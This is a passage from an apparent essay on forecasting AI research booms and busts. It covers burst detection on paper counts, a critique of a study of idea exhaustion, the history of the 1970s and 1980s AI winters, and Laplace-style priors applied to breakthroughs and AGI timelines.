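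1. For each year *t*, write down *r*, the number of papers on the topic, and *d*, the number of papers in all.
2. Divide the sum of all the *r* by the sum of all the *d*. This is the ordinary rate, *p*₀.
3. Multiply *p*₀ by a factor *s*, usually 2, to get the burst rate, *p*₁.
4. For each year, work out how well each state fits the count. The cost of a state with rate *p* is −ln[C(*d*, *r*) *pʳ* (1 − *p*)^(*d* − *r*)], where C(*d*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* papers out of *d*. The expression in the brackets is the probability of exactly *r* papers on the topic, so an unlikely count has a high cost.
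5. Add a charge of γ ln *n* each time the topic enters a burst, where *n* is the number of years and γ is usually 1. Leaving a burst is free.
6. Choose the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. The *weight* of a burst is the cost it saves compared with treating the same years as ordinary.

The penalty in step 5 keeps the method from reporting a burst every time a single year is high. For "expert" at IAAI, *p*₀ is 37 out of 159, or 23%, and *p*₁ is 47%. The best candidate for a burst is 1991, with eight papers out of 21. The ordinary state scores 2.88 that year and the burst state 2.04 (lower is better), an improvement of 0.84. But the penalty for entering a burst is ln 8, or 2.08, which exceeds that improvement, and every other year fits the ordinary state better. The method therefore finds no burst, which seems right for a word whose boom was already over. A free Python package,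 *BURST DETECTION*, does these calculations.

With large data sets, the penalty for entering the burst state hardly matters, so burst detection is little more than a threshold on a topic's share of papers. In Khanbayov and Kurban's conference papers, the ordinary rate for diffusion models is 5.8%, and a year fits the burst state better once the topic's share passes about 8.4%. The burst state improves the fit by about 370 in 2024 and 330 in 2025, compared with a penalty of 2.2.

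The threshold also moves as new data arrive. Diffusion models had roughly 6.4% of papers in 2023. This is below the threshold calculated from data up to 2025, which puts the start of the burst in 2024. The same calculation at the end of 2023 would have given an ordinary rate of 1.9%, a threshold of 2.7% and a burst that started in 2023. Later papers in the burst raised the ordinary rate, and therefore the threshold, which delayed the calculated start. A forecaster who wants a stable date should fix the ordinary rate from an earlier period.

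Kleinberg tried the method on every word in the titles of two database conferences from 1975 to 2001. Most of the 30 heaviest bursts were recognisable research topics, such as "object-oriented" from 1987 to 1994 and "xml" from 1999. Others reflected writing habits. "Data" and "base" surged in the late 1970s mainly because many authors wrote "data base" as two words. "How" had a burst in the titles of two theory conferences from 1982 to 1988, when titles beginning "How to" were in fashion. So someone has to read the titles behind a burst before treating it as a change in research.

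He also checked whether the method finds bursts in data that have none. He shuffled the arrival times of his e-mails, leaving their text unchanged, and repeated this 100 times. The total weight of the bursts averaged 25,141 in the shuffled versions, compared with 369,980 in the real one. A forecaster can run the same test on papers by shuffling their publication years.

### Do bigger breakthroughs burn out faster?

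Lu and colleagues make the most ambitious use of paper counts so far. They argue that each AI breakthrough attracts researchers and so depletes the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough must come from, and that stronger breakthroughs do this faster. If they are right, a forecaster should expect the LLM boom to run out of new ideas sooner than earlier booms did. They use the 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 that have abstracts in OpenAlex.

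Their evidence that attention has narrowed uses the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. Here it measures how unevenly papers are spread across keywords, where a paper counts towards a keyword if that keyword is among its ten most distinctive words. If four keywords appear in 25 papers each, the coefficient is 0. If three appear in 10 papers each and the fourth in 70, it is 0.45. For computer science, the coefficient stayed at about 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 over the next eight years. It also rises when five or 15 keywords are used per paper, though its level differs. The coefficient for citations rose as well, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

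A Gini coefficient can rise even when researchers' attention has not narrowed. Adding a fifth keyword that appears in only one paper to the second example raises the coefficient from 0.45 to 0.55, and a growing literature adds many such rare words. However, computer science also grew a lot between 1990 and 2017 while the coefficient stayed flat, so growth alone does not explain the sudden change well. This is some evidence that the narrowing is real. But AlexNet did not noticeably change the coefficient in 2012, so only one clear change supports the claim that stronger breakthroughs narrow attention more.

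The migration data are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues labelled each of 3.7 million authors by the subfield in which they published most each year, and counted 918,862 changes of label, of which 53.8% ended in AI. Because that share is above half, more moves must have been into AI than out of it. But the figure covers all 36 years, and AI had a net gain in every one of them, so the inflow began long before the Transformer or AlexNet.

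They also describe the typical migrant as mid-career, because the chance of moving peaks at an age of 31.8. But their supplement defines age as years since a person's first publication, so the peak describes someone nearer to retirement. Another finding is that peer reviewers' confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. This drop comes from a changing mix of conferences, since most of the 45 venues enter the data only in 2023 or 2024.

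The claim about exhaustion depends on how Lu and colleagues count ideas. They treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. It is "stable" in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten use it the next. It is born when it first becomes stable, and dies after three years in a row without being stable. The share of newborn ideas rose after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and declined each time. To the number of living ideas in each period they fit a logistic curve, the S-shape that biologists use for a population approaching the most its surroundings can support:

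L(*t*) = *n*₀ + *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

The curve starts near *n*₀ and levels off at a ceiling of *n*₀ + *K*. The growth rate *r* sets how steep it is, and growth is fastest in year *t*₀. After another date, *t_d*, they multiply the curve by e^(−*r_d*(*t* − *t_d*)), where *r_d* is a positive rate of decline. They report that the ceiling rose with each breakthrough and that the number of ideas then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. For LLMs, they report that the curve began to bend downwards before it reached the new ceiling.

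A noun is a rough stand-in for an idea. The method would have counted "covid" as a new idea in 2020 but missed "attention", the central mechanism of the Transformer, because the word was common in computer science long before 2017. Lu and colleagues partly address this problem by repeating the analysis with a second noun-finding program and with whole noun phrases, and they get the same pattern. Noun phrases would pick up "attention mechanism", but they would not remove "covid" or correct for authors who let an LLM draft their abstracts, which might make the vocabulary more uniform even if the ideas were as varied as before.

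The fitted curve can't test whether exhaustion happens, because the formula assumes it. The curve also has six parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly counts, so it could pass through almost any values. The text gives no estimates of *r_d*, the parameter that would show whether decline is speeding up. The methods also don't describe a separate curve for LLMs, since the last of the three fitted periods covers everything after 2017. A fairer test would also fit a plain logistic curve and compare how well each curve predicts years left out of the fitting.

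The most serious problem is that the results for the last two years rely on incomplete data. Lu and colleagues used a copy of OpenAlex from December 2025, which could not have included every paper of that year. No noun can yet count as stable in 2025, because that requires ten papers in 2026. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if ten papers from the incomplete 2025 records use it. Missing papers therefore reduce the number of births counted, and can make deaths appear earlier, in the same period as the supposed LLM decline. The effect may be small. Lu and colleagues found births in structural biology rising again from 2024, although those data also end in 2025.

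Structural biology provides a test of whether the pattern depends on AI's close ties to industry. New ideas in that field rose and fell after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules that academic laboratories developed, and did so again, less strongly, after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This supports the view that a breakthrough brings a wave of new ideas that later subsides, in AI and elsewhere. It provides little evidence on whether the waves from stronger breakthroughs subside faster, and AI has only three cases to test that. Each of the three was also stronger than the one before, so anything else that changed over the same years, such as the size of the field, could explain the faster declines equally well.

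Lu and colleagues are cautious about LLMs. They call the period since 2022 "too thin for a definitive claim" and say that neither paper counts nor peer reviews can reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle. Anyone with the data could test the study's weakest point now by cutting the records off at the end of 2015, running the same procedure, and checking whether a decline appears in the final years and then disappears when the later papers are added back. If it does, the downturn in LLM ideas is probably also an artefact of where the records end. Until someone has tried this, the study is a reason to expect research topics to become less varied during a boom, but not to predict an earlier bust.

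## How to tell whether a bust took place: the 1970s and the 1980s

Histories of AI usually list two busts, which one version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* dates to about 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. The evidence for the second is much stronger. During the 1970s, some famous laboratories lost funding or had to accept stricter conditions for it, but the field as a whole grew. In the late 1980s, an AI industry collapsed and interest in AI fell for a decade or more, though American government funding held up longer than most accounts suggest.

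### The usual story of the 1970s

The story starts in 1966 with a damning report on machine translation by ALPAC, a panel of scientists that the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored to review progress in the field. American funding for machine translation then dried up, as Haigh recounts in his Communications of the ACM column on the 1970s.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. He supported practical work on industrial automation and computer studies of the brain. He opposed the work that was supposed to unite them, mainly attempts to build intelligent robots, which he thought had achieved very little. He doubted that AI was valid as "an integrated field of research" (quoted in the Royal Society's *Brain boxes*, 2025). He praised SHRDLU highly, but added that "One swallow does not make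 a summer". The council published his report in 1973, and it is usually blamed for a collapse in British support for AI.

The Lighthill report was less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered the report's direction beforehand. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. If so, the report came about partly because officials already wanted a cut. When a funding agency commissions a sceptical review, forecasters should probably lower their estimate of next year's budget before the review appears.

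In the United States, most of the money for AI came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense. In the 1960s, ARPA gave large sums to a few laboratories without asking for specific results. Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the department to research with a direct military use. Haigh dates this law to 1973, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) dates it to 1969. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman also place it in the defence budget for 1970, and add that Congress repealed it a year later. The earlier date is probably right. If so, the law can't have been a reaction to the Lighthill report.

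The department kept its stricter policies after the repeal. In 1972, Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name, making it DARPA. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wanted every project to have milestones and a measure of success. He said AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", and by his own account he threw them into turmoil.

### What grew in the 1970s

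Haigh accepts that these things happened but disputes that they amounted to a bust across the field. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership therefore grew by about 19% a year in the four years before Lighthill's report and about 23% a year in the five years after it.

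SIGART's share of the ACM's membership also grew, from at most 2.4% in 1969 to 9% in 1978. One ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART in 1978, which implies a total ACM membership of about 38,500. The ACM had grown by less than 50% since 1969, so it must have had more than 25,600 members then, of whom only about 620 were in SIGART.

Haigh's other measure is how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of English-language books. Its use stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, usually described as a golden age for AI, and then rose steadily from 1970 to 1980. Other evidence also suggests that the field grew in the 1970s. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977, and AI researchers in the United States founded their own national association in 1979.

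Neither SIGART membership nor mentions of AI in books measures funding. Joining SIGART didn't guarantee a job or a grant, and many members may have had only a loose connection with AI research. The group's bulletin later described part of the American AI community as a "diffuse set of researchers and developers in other fields" who thought AI might be relevant to them. Such people could keep joining while the main AI laboratories shrank. Books also mention AI for many reasons, including to criticise it.

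### Where the money went

Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal of Haigh, so the best test of his argument is what other historians have found about grants. Their findings lend it support. According to the National Research Council, the flow of DARPA's AI money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much" as the rules tightened, though researchers now had to write interim reports and show more tangible results.

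But some kinds of work did lose funding. The National Research Council reports that Lighthill's criticisms prompted the Department of Defense to set up its own review, after which DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots. Haigh considers it unclear whether Lighthill had much effect outside Britain, but the American review is the best evidence that he did.

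Funding for basic research also fell. Roland reports that DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its budget on basic research and 40% on applied research in the early 1970s, and that Heilmeier's policies essentially reversed the proportions. Heilmeier held the total budget flat at a time of high inflation, so the reversal would have cut basic research by about a third and raised applied research by about half, before adjusting for inflation. These figures cover all of the office's computing research, so AI's loss could have been larger or smaller.

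The clearest cut was in speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme costing $3 million a year, and it planned to fund another five years. Its advisers set the target of a system that could understand a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it, but nobody had worked out the details of the test at the start. Some DARPA managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency ended it. In effect, the funding decision depended on a forecast without a proper resolution rule. When DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

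The term "funding bust" therefore fits American machine translation after 1966 and DARPA's speech research after 1976. Funding for basic computing research also tightened, presumably for AI as well. Britain is harder to judge without totals for AI grants. A 1982 review recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the laboratory had run down but doesn't show whether AI funding fell across the country.

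Haigh seems right that there was no field-wide bust in the 1970s. He has since described the decade as a funding "frost" at the elite American laboratories, according to the podcast network TWiT. He plausibly explains that people remember something worse because the researchers who lost easy money worked at the most visible laboratories, and they and their students were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. If the 1970s don't count, AI has had one completed field-wide bust instead of two.

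### How expert systems took off

The boom of the 1980s began with a technical idea from Stanford. In the 1970s researchers there built MYCIN, an expert system that diagnosed blood infections. They kept its medical rules separate from the "inference engine" that applied them, so anyone could replace those rules with rules about another subject. To write new rules, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, tested a set of rules on sample cases, traced each mistake to the rules behind it, and asked the specialist for corrections. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional.

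XCON then seemed to show that expert systems could save money. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built it for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose VAX computers came in many configurations. XCON used rules, 480 at first, to turn each customer's requirements into a specification for the factory. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems mentioned XCON, as Haigh notes in his Communications of the ACM column on the 1980s.

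Western governments joined in because they feared Japanese competition. In October 1981 the Japanese trade ministry announced a ten-year project to develop a "Fifth Generation" of computers capable of human intelligence. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American response, warning that Japan might overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain and the European Community started their own programmes. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. It planned a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

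Companies and investors followed. Large firms set up AI groups, and one entrepreneur recalled that a new expert system company seemed to appear every week. Two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers favoured.

### Why the boom ended

Expert systems were expensive to maintain because specialists had to rewrite the rules whenever a company's products or practices changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Assuming, as a guess, that each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, which DEC could easily afford out of savings of $40 million. A company that saved $4 million with a similar team would have lost money. Few companies had an application as valuable as DEC's, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

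Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Ordinary engineering workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved so quickly that they undermined the market for specialised hardware. Someone could have predicted this from trends in computer performance without knowing anything about the merits of expert systems.

The military projects also disappointed. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, partly because of budget cuts. The pilot's assistant did well in a demonstration in March 1988, but DARPA then ordered the Air Force to turn it into a low-risk product for an existing aircraft. The version that engineers demonstrated in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Roland reports that insiders considered it a failure. No such system was in use by the end of the 1990s.

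The market for expert systems failed mainly because most customers couldn't build up the skills to use them well. Hype alone doesn't explain the collapse. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a bold and disputed idea, produced impressive prototypes and were sold by startups with close ties to universities, yet one of those startups, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. How often customers renew or expand their systems is therefore probably a better warning sign than extravagant publicity.

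### How deep the bust was

The available measures of the second bust disagree about when it began, and some show no bust at all.

| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal funding for AI research | 1984–1988 | $106 million to $274 million (+159%) | National Research Council |
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 to about 1999 | Sharp fall | Communications of the ACM |
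| Mentions of AI in English-language books | Late 1980s to 2010 | Fell by more than two-thirds | Communications of the ACM |
| DARPA's information sciences budget | 1991–1996 | $35 million to $22 million (−37%) | National Research Council |
| AI-related US patents per year | 1985–1996 | About 100 to over 900 | National Research Council |
| AI funding and publications in South Korea | Late 1980s to early 1990s | Steady rise | Communications of the ACM |

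Federal funding grew by 49% in 1985 and 60% in 1986, but by only 2% in 1987 and 7% in 1988. Rapid growth therefore ended in 1987, the year usually given for the start of the winter, but spending was still at its highest in 1988, the last year of the series. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, an early sign of trouble, though civilian agencies made up the difference.

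The best available budget figure for the 1990s is DARPA's budget for information sciences, which fell by more than a third in five years. It also covered microelectronics and software development, so it is an imprecise measure of AI funding. Haigh writes that grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and postdocs. He has found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers.

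Conference attendance is the best evidence that people lost interest, because it fell for about 13 years and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s. By then researchers had spread from the two general conferences that dominated in the 1980s to about a dozen on subjects such as robots and computer vision. Counting only those two would have made the slump look longer than it was. The rise in patents is weaker evidence of the field's health than it looks, because the patent office changed its rules on algorithms during the period and patents may reflect research done years earlier.

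Labels distort these measures in both directions. Companies that kept using rule-based programs under other names made the bust look deeper than it was. The Strategic Computing Initiative made it look shallower, because it kept its own line in DARPA's budget until 1993 even though DARPA had largely given up on the programme's original goal. Its managers kept most of its funding by moving it from machine intelligence towards faster computers for scientific calculation.

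### The 1984 panel as a forecast

At the AAAI panel in 1984, Drew McDermott described his worst case for "five years from now" in enough detail to check it.

| Part of the worst case | Position in 1989 |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles fail | Half true: DARPA had dropped the vehicle but kept most of the programme's money |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project goes nowhere and its government gets out of computing | Too early to say: the ten-year plan still had time to run |
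| Every startup fails | False: many did, but Gensym, founded in 1986, built a substantial business |
| All the large companies lose interest | False: DEC had 59 people maintaining its systems |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | False: federal agencies had spent $274 million the year before |
| Everybody renames their projects | Partly true: many people did |

Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk about AI as a brand, says that all of this had happened by 1989, though he follows the claim with a "but". His claim is too strong, because the scenario contains the words "every", "all" and "anything", and taken literally it did not come true. McDermott was therefore right to call it unlikely, but he also called "a milder version" unlikely, and that is roughly what happened.

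He gave no probability, so his forecast has no Brier score. If "not very likely" meant 10%, the score would be 0.01 for the literal scenario and 0.81 for the milder one.

The other speakers' forecasts, in the transcript by McDermott and colleagues, have had less attention. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a "shakeout" among AI hardware makers and expert system companies, while government funding held steady or grew. This was accurate for the next four years. But when an audience member asked whether DARPA might abandon another programme, as it had with speech recognition, he put the chances at "nil", and DARPA dropped the self-driving vehicle three years later.

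Roger Schank of Yale came closest to explaining why the boom would end. He pointed out that large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had little training in the subject, and predicted that the companies would be disappointed and turn against AI. John McDermott, who had built XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw their support and thought they would become better informed instead. Few people knew more about building a successful expert system, but his experience came from an unusually successful one.

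There were also warning signs in the room. One questioner asked for examples of expert systems in successful use other than XCON. McDermott named several, but admitted that he didn't know how much companies used the ones from outside DEC or how much money those systems saved. A man from a large company said that his group was already "trying to drop the term 'AI'" to keep expectations down. Conference attendance didn't peak until two years later, so people can start dropping the name well before a bust.

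A mathematician in the audience made a forecast from a reference class. In the early 1960s, he said, universities couldn't produce enough mathematics PhDs, and by the end of the decade many graduates couldn't find jobs in the subject. Aerospace had been through a similar cycle. He expected AI to survive, but with fewer jobs than the people in the room hoped for.

### A checklist for declaring a bust

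Anyone who claims that a bust has taken place, or wants to forecast one, should be able to answer these questions:

1. *Where?* Name the country and the field. Machine translation in the United States had a funding bust in the 1960s, but AI as a whole did not.
2. *In which measure?* SIGART's growth can't show that grants were plentiful.
3. *Was there a boom first?* Without one, a fall is only a decline.
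4. *How far did it fall, and for how long?* Fix both numbers before looking at the data, and adjust money for inflation.
5. *Did the share fall as well as the total?* If the whole of computing shrank, the cause may have nothing to do with AI.
6. *Did the work continue under another name, or the name continue with different work?* Check what the people and the money moved on to.
7. *How many institutions did it affect?* Three famous laboratories can dominate the memoirs of a period without being typical of it.
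8. *When did it end?* Use the same rule for the end as for the start. The version of the Wikipedia article that Haigh quotes ended the second winter in 1993, a later version ends it in 2000, and Haigh himself calls it a two-decade slump.

For example, a forecaster could define a bust in American AI funding as three years in a row of federal spending on AI research at least 25% below its previous peak, adjusted for inflation and including AI research under any other name. By that rule there was no bust between 1984 and 1988. The 1990s might qualify, but to find out, someone would have to count AI grants across all the agencies, including grants that no longer used the words "artificial intelligence".

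## Estimating the chance of a breakthrough from past rates alone

Three breakthroughs in the 70 years since Dartmouth is an average of about 4% a year. Using this average alone treats the rate as known, but three events could easily have come from a true rate of 2% or 10% a year. Several methods instead average over all the rates that could have produced the record. They use little more than the number of past events and the time elapsed, so they are a natural starting point for a forecaster with no theory of when the next breakthrough is due.

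### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what chance someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if all they knew was that it had risen every day so far. His answer, *Laplace's rule*, is that after S successes in T trials, the chance of success on the next trial is (S+1)/(T+2). The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before any trials, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The formula is the average value of p after taking the record into account.

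The result is the same as if one had seen one success and one failure before the record began. The imagined success, or *virtual success*, gives an event that has never happened a probability above zero. To forecast several trials ahead, one can find the chance that they all fail by multiplying the chances of failure on each trial, adding each failure to the record before calculating the next.

Laplace's rule requires a count of past trials. Each day is a natural trial for sunrises, but breakthroughs have no natural trial, so the estimate depends on how we divide up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want to estimate the chance of one in the next ten. One treats a decade as a single trial and gets (0+1)/(1+2), or 33%. The other treats each year as a trial.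 The chance of no earthquake is then 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, so the chance of an earthquake is 48%. If they divide the decade into N trials, the chance of no earthquake is (N+1)/(2N+1), which approaches one half as N grows.

They disagree because Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. Before seeing any data, the first seismologist gave an earthquake in the first decade a 50% chance. The second gave it 91%, because the chance that ten yearly trials all fail is only 1/11. Choosing shorter trials therefore amounts to assuming that earthquakes are more frequent.

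### A rule without trials

Sevilla and Erdil's repair does away with trials. It takes four steps:

1. Suppose that events arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ a year, which statisticians call a *Poisson process*. The chance of no event in the next t years is e^(−λt). The probability of a record with S events in T years is proportional to λ^S e^(−λT).
2. Give each possible value of λ a starting weight. The weights should describe the same beliefs whether λ is in events per year or events per month, and only weights proportional to 1/λ do so. They treat a rate between one and two events a century as exactly as likely as a rate between one and two a year.
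3. Multiply the starting weights by the probability of the record. The new weights are proportional to λ^(S−1) e^(−λT).
4. Average e^(−λt) over the new weights. The area under the curve λ^(S−1) e^(−aλ) is proportional to a^(−S), so the average is (T+t)^(−S) divided by T^(−S), or (1 + t/T)^(−S).

This is the chance of no event in the next t years. It depends only on the ratio of t to T, so it is the same whether time is measured in days, years or decades.

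If no event has happened yet (S = 0), the formula gives a 100% chance that none ever will, because the 1/λ weights add up to infinity near a rate of zero. To fix this, Sevilla and Erdil add a virtual success, which changes the exponent to −(S+1). They get the same result for S = 0 by applying Laplace's rule with shorter and shorter trials, and by using a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. They recommend adding the virtual success every time, because if it were added only when S = 0, the formula would give the same answer for no events as for one.

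A further adjustment applies when the record starts with an event. Someone who begins counting earthquakes at the first one on the list was bound to find an earthquake there, so finding it is no evidence about the rate. It has to come off the count, which leaves S−1 events. The exponent therefore depends on two choices:

| Observation period | With a virtual success | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed independently of the events | −(S+1) | −S |
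| Starts at the first event | −S | −(S−1) |

Sevilla and Erdil's summary table follows the column with a virtual success, but their main worked example does not, which can confuse anyone trying to copy it. The example uses earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile, which struck in 2010, 2014 and 2015. Writing in 2022, they rounded the gaps between earthquakes to four years and one year, followed by seven years without another, and estimated the chance of one in the next 7.5 years. The three periods contribute λe^(−4λ), λe^(−λ) and e^(−7λ), which multiply to λ²e^(−12λ). Multiplying by the plain 1/λ weights gives λe^(−12λ), so the exponent is −2, or −(S−1), and the chance of another earthquake is 62%. With the exponent in their table, −3, the chance would be 77%.

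The two answers get closer as more events are recorded. Chile had 14 such earthquakes from 1906 to 2022, and for that longer record the two exponents give 56% and 58%. With only three events, the virtual success is a large part of the evidence. Sevilla and Erdil admit that it makes forecasts "aggressive", though no more so than Laplace's own rule. When there are few events, it seems best to report both figures.

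### The list of breakthroughs

AlexNet in 2012, the Transformer in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022 make a typical short list, although it mixes a contest win, a publication and a product launch. The record starts at the first event, so T is 14 years and S is 3. The chance of no breakthrough in the next five years is (1 + 5/14)^(−3), or 40%, with a virtual success and (1 + 5/14)^(−2), or 54%, without one. The chance of at least one is therefore 60% or 46%. Other lists give very different results:

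| Breakthroughs counted | T | With a virtual success | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, 2017, 2022 | 14 | 60% | 46% |
| 2013, 2023, 2023 (mass adoption of neural networks, language models and diffusion models) | 13 | 62% | 48% |
| 1986, 2012, 2017, 2022 | 40 | 38% | 30% |
| The same four, with the period fixed at 1956–2026 | 70 | 29% | 24% |

Adding backpropagation in 1986 to the list cuts the estimate from 60% to 38%, even though it adds a success, because it also adds 26 years in which nothing else on the list happened. The choice of list therefore matters more here than the choice of exponent, and mathematics can't settle it. A forecaster who starts in 2012 is in effect assuming that AI research before then is no guide to AI research now. That may be right, but it is a judgment about AI that needs a separate argument.

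The dates also give some reason to doubt that the rate is constant. If it had been constant since 1986, the chance of all three later breakthroughs falling in the last 14 of the 40 years would be (14/40)³, or about 4%. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the 14-year window was chosen after looking at the dates. Breakthroughs may have become more frequent, or people who compile such lists may remember recent ones better.

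One way to test the rule is to apply it at five-year intervals from 1991, each time using only the breakthroughs that had happened by then. With a virtual success, starting the record at 1986, it gives these forecasts:

| End of year | Chance of a breakthrough in the next five years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 50% | None |
| 1996 | 33% | None |
| 2001 | 25% | None |
| 2006 | 20% | None |
| 2011 | 17% | AlexNet |
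| 2016 | 27% | Transformer |
| 2021 | 33% | ChatGPT |

The rule gave its lowest forecast just before AlexNet. Its average Brier score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Seven forecasts are too few to reject the rule, and the list of breakthroughs was made with hindsight. A forecaster in 1991 would surely have included expert systems. But the test provides no evidence that counting the dates of past breakthroughs helps predict when the next one will come.

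Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. At the end of 1987, a year after the backpropagation paper, it would have given an 83% chance of another breakthrough within five years. They also warn against using it when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. If an event has never happened, the formula gives a 50% chance that it will happen within a period as long as the one that has already passed, so a building that has stood for a month would have a 50% chance of coming down in the next month.

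### Forecasting something that has never happened

The same problem affects forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates the probability that AGI would arrive by the end of 2036. Its definition of AGI also requires the AI to do these tasks as well as any human, at no greater cost.

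Davidson starts with Laplace's rule. AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance for 2021. The chance of failure in all 16 years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of success. He thinks this is too high, because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The 64 years of failure since then lower the estimate but don't fully correct for that initial optimism.

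His alternative has four inputs:

- *Start time*: the year from which failures count as evidence. His main choice is 1956.
- *Trial definition*: what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.
- *First-trial probability*: the chance of success one would have given to the very first trial.
- *Number of virtual successes*: how firmly to hold on to that first estimate as failures come in. A higher number means slower changes.

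If the first trial has a 1/N chance of success and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1, which gives a 1/364 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, over the 16 years to 2036.

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson bases it on four reference classes, and calls all the arguments from them "fairly weak":

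- Ambitious technologies that an established field of science or engineering set out to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he gets about 1/300, or a 25% chance of success in the first century. He considers this class the most informative.
- Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. He assumes there were ten, and expects fewer than one in twenty of them to succeed within ten years, which implies a first-trial probability below about 1/100.
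- Technologies that transformed work and society. If there have been two in history, and allowing for the faster pace of modern technology, the chance in any year should be below 1/130.
- Famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians settle at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He has better data for this class than for the others, but considers it the least relevant.

From these he settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise clear introduction, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his central forecast for 2036. The first-trial probability behind it is 1/300, or a third of 1%. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a forecast of about 15%.

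The number of virtual successes matters less. If someone starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and sees 50 failures, the estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the fall to 1/150 the most reasonable and favours a number between 0.5 and 1. Varying the number within that range changes the forecast for 2036 by less than a percentage point.

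The start time also has little effect on the forecast, at least when the first-trial probability is low. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times, would lower the forecast to 0.2% if every year counted equally as a failure. But an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one because technology advanced so slowly then. Weighting the years by population, economic growth or technical progress makes the whole period before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, which gives a forecast of about 3%.

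### Counting researchers or computing power

AI had far more researchers in 2020 than in 1960, so it seems odd to count each year as one equal trial. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI requires, and going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 might be as big a step as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

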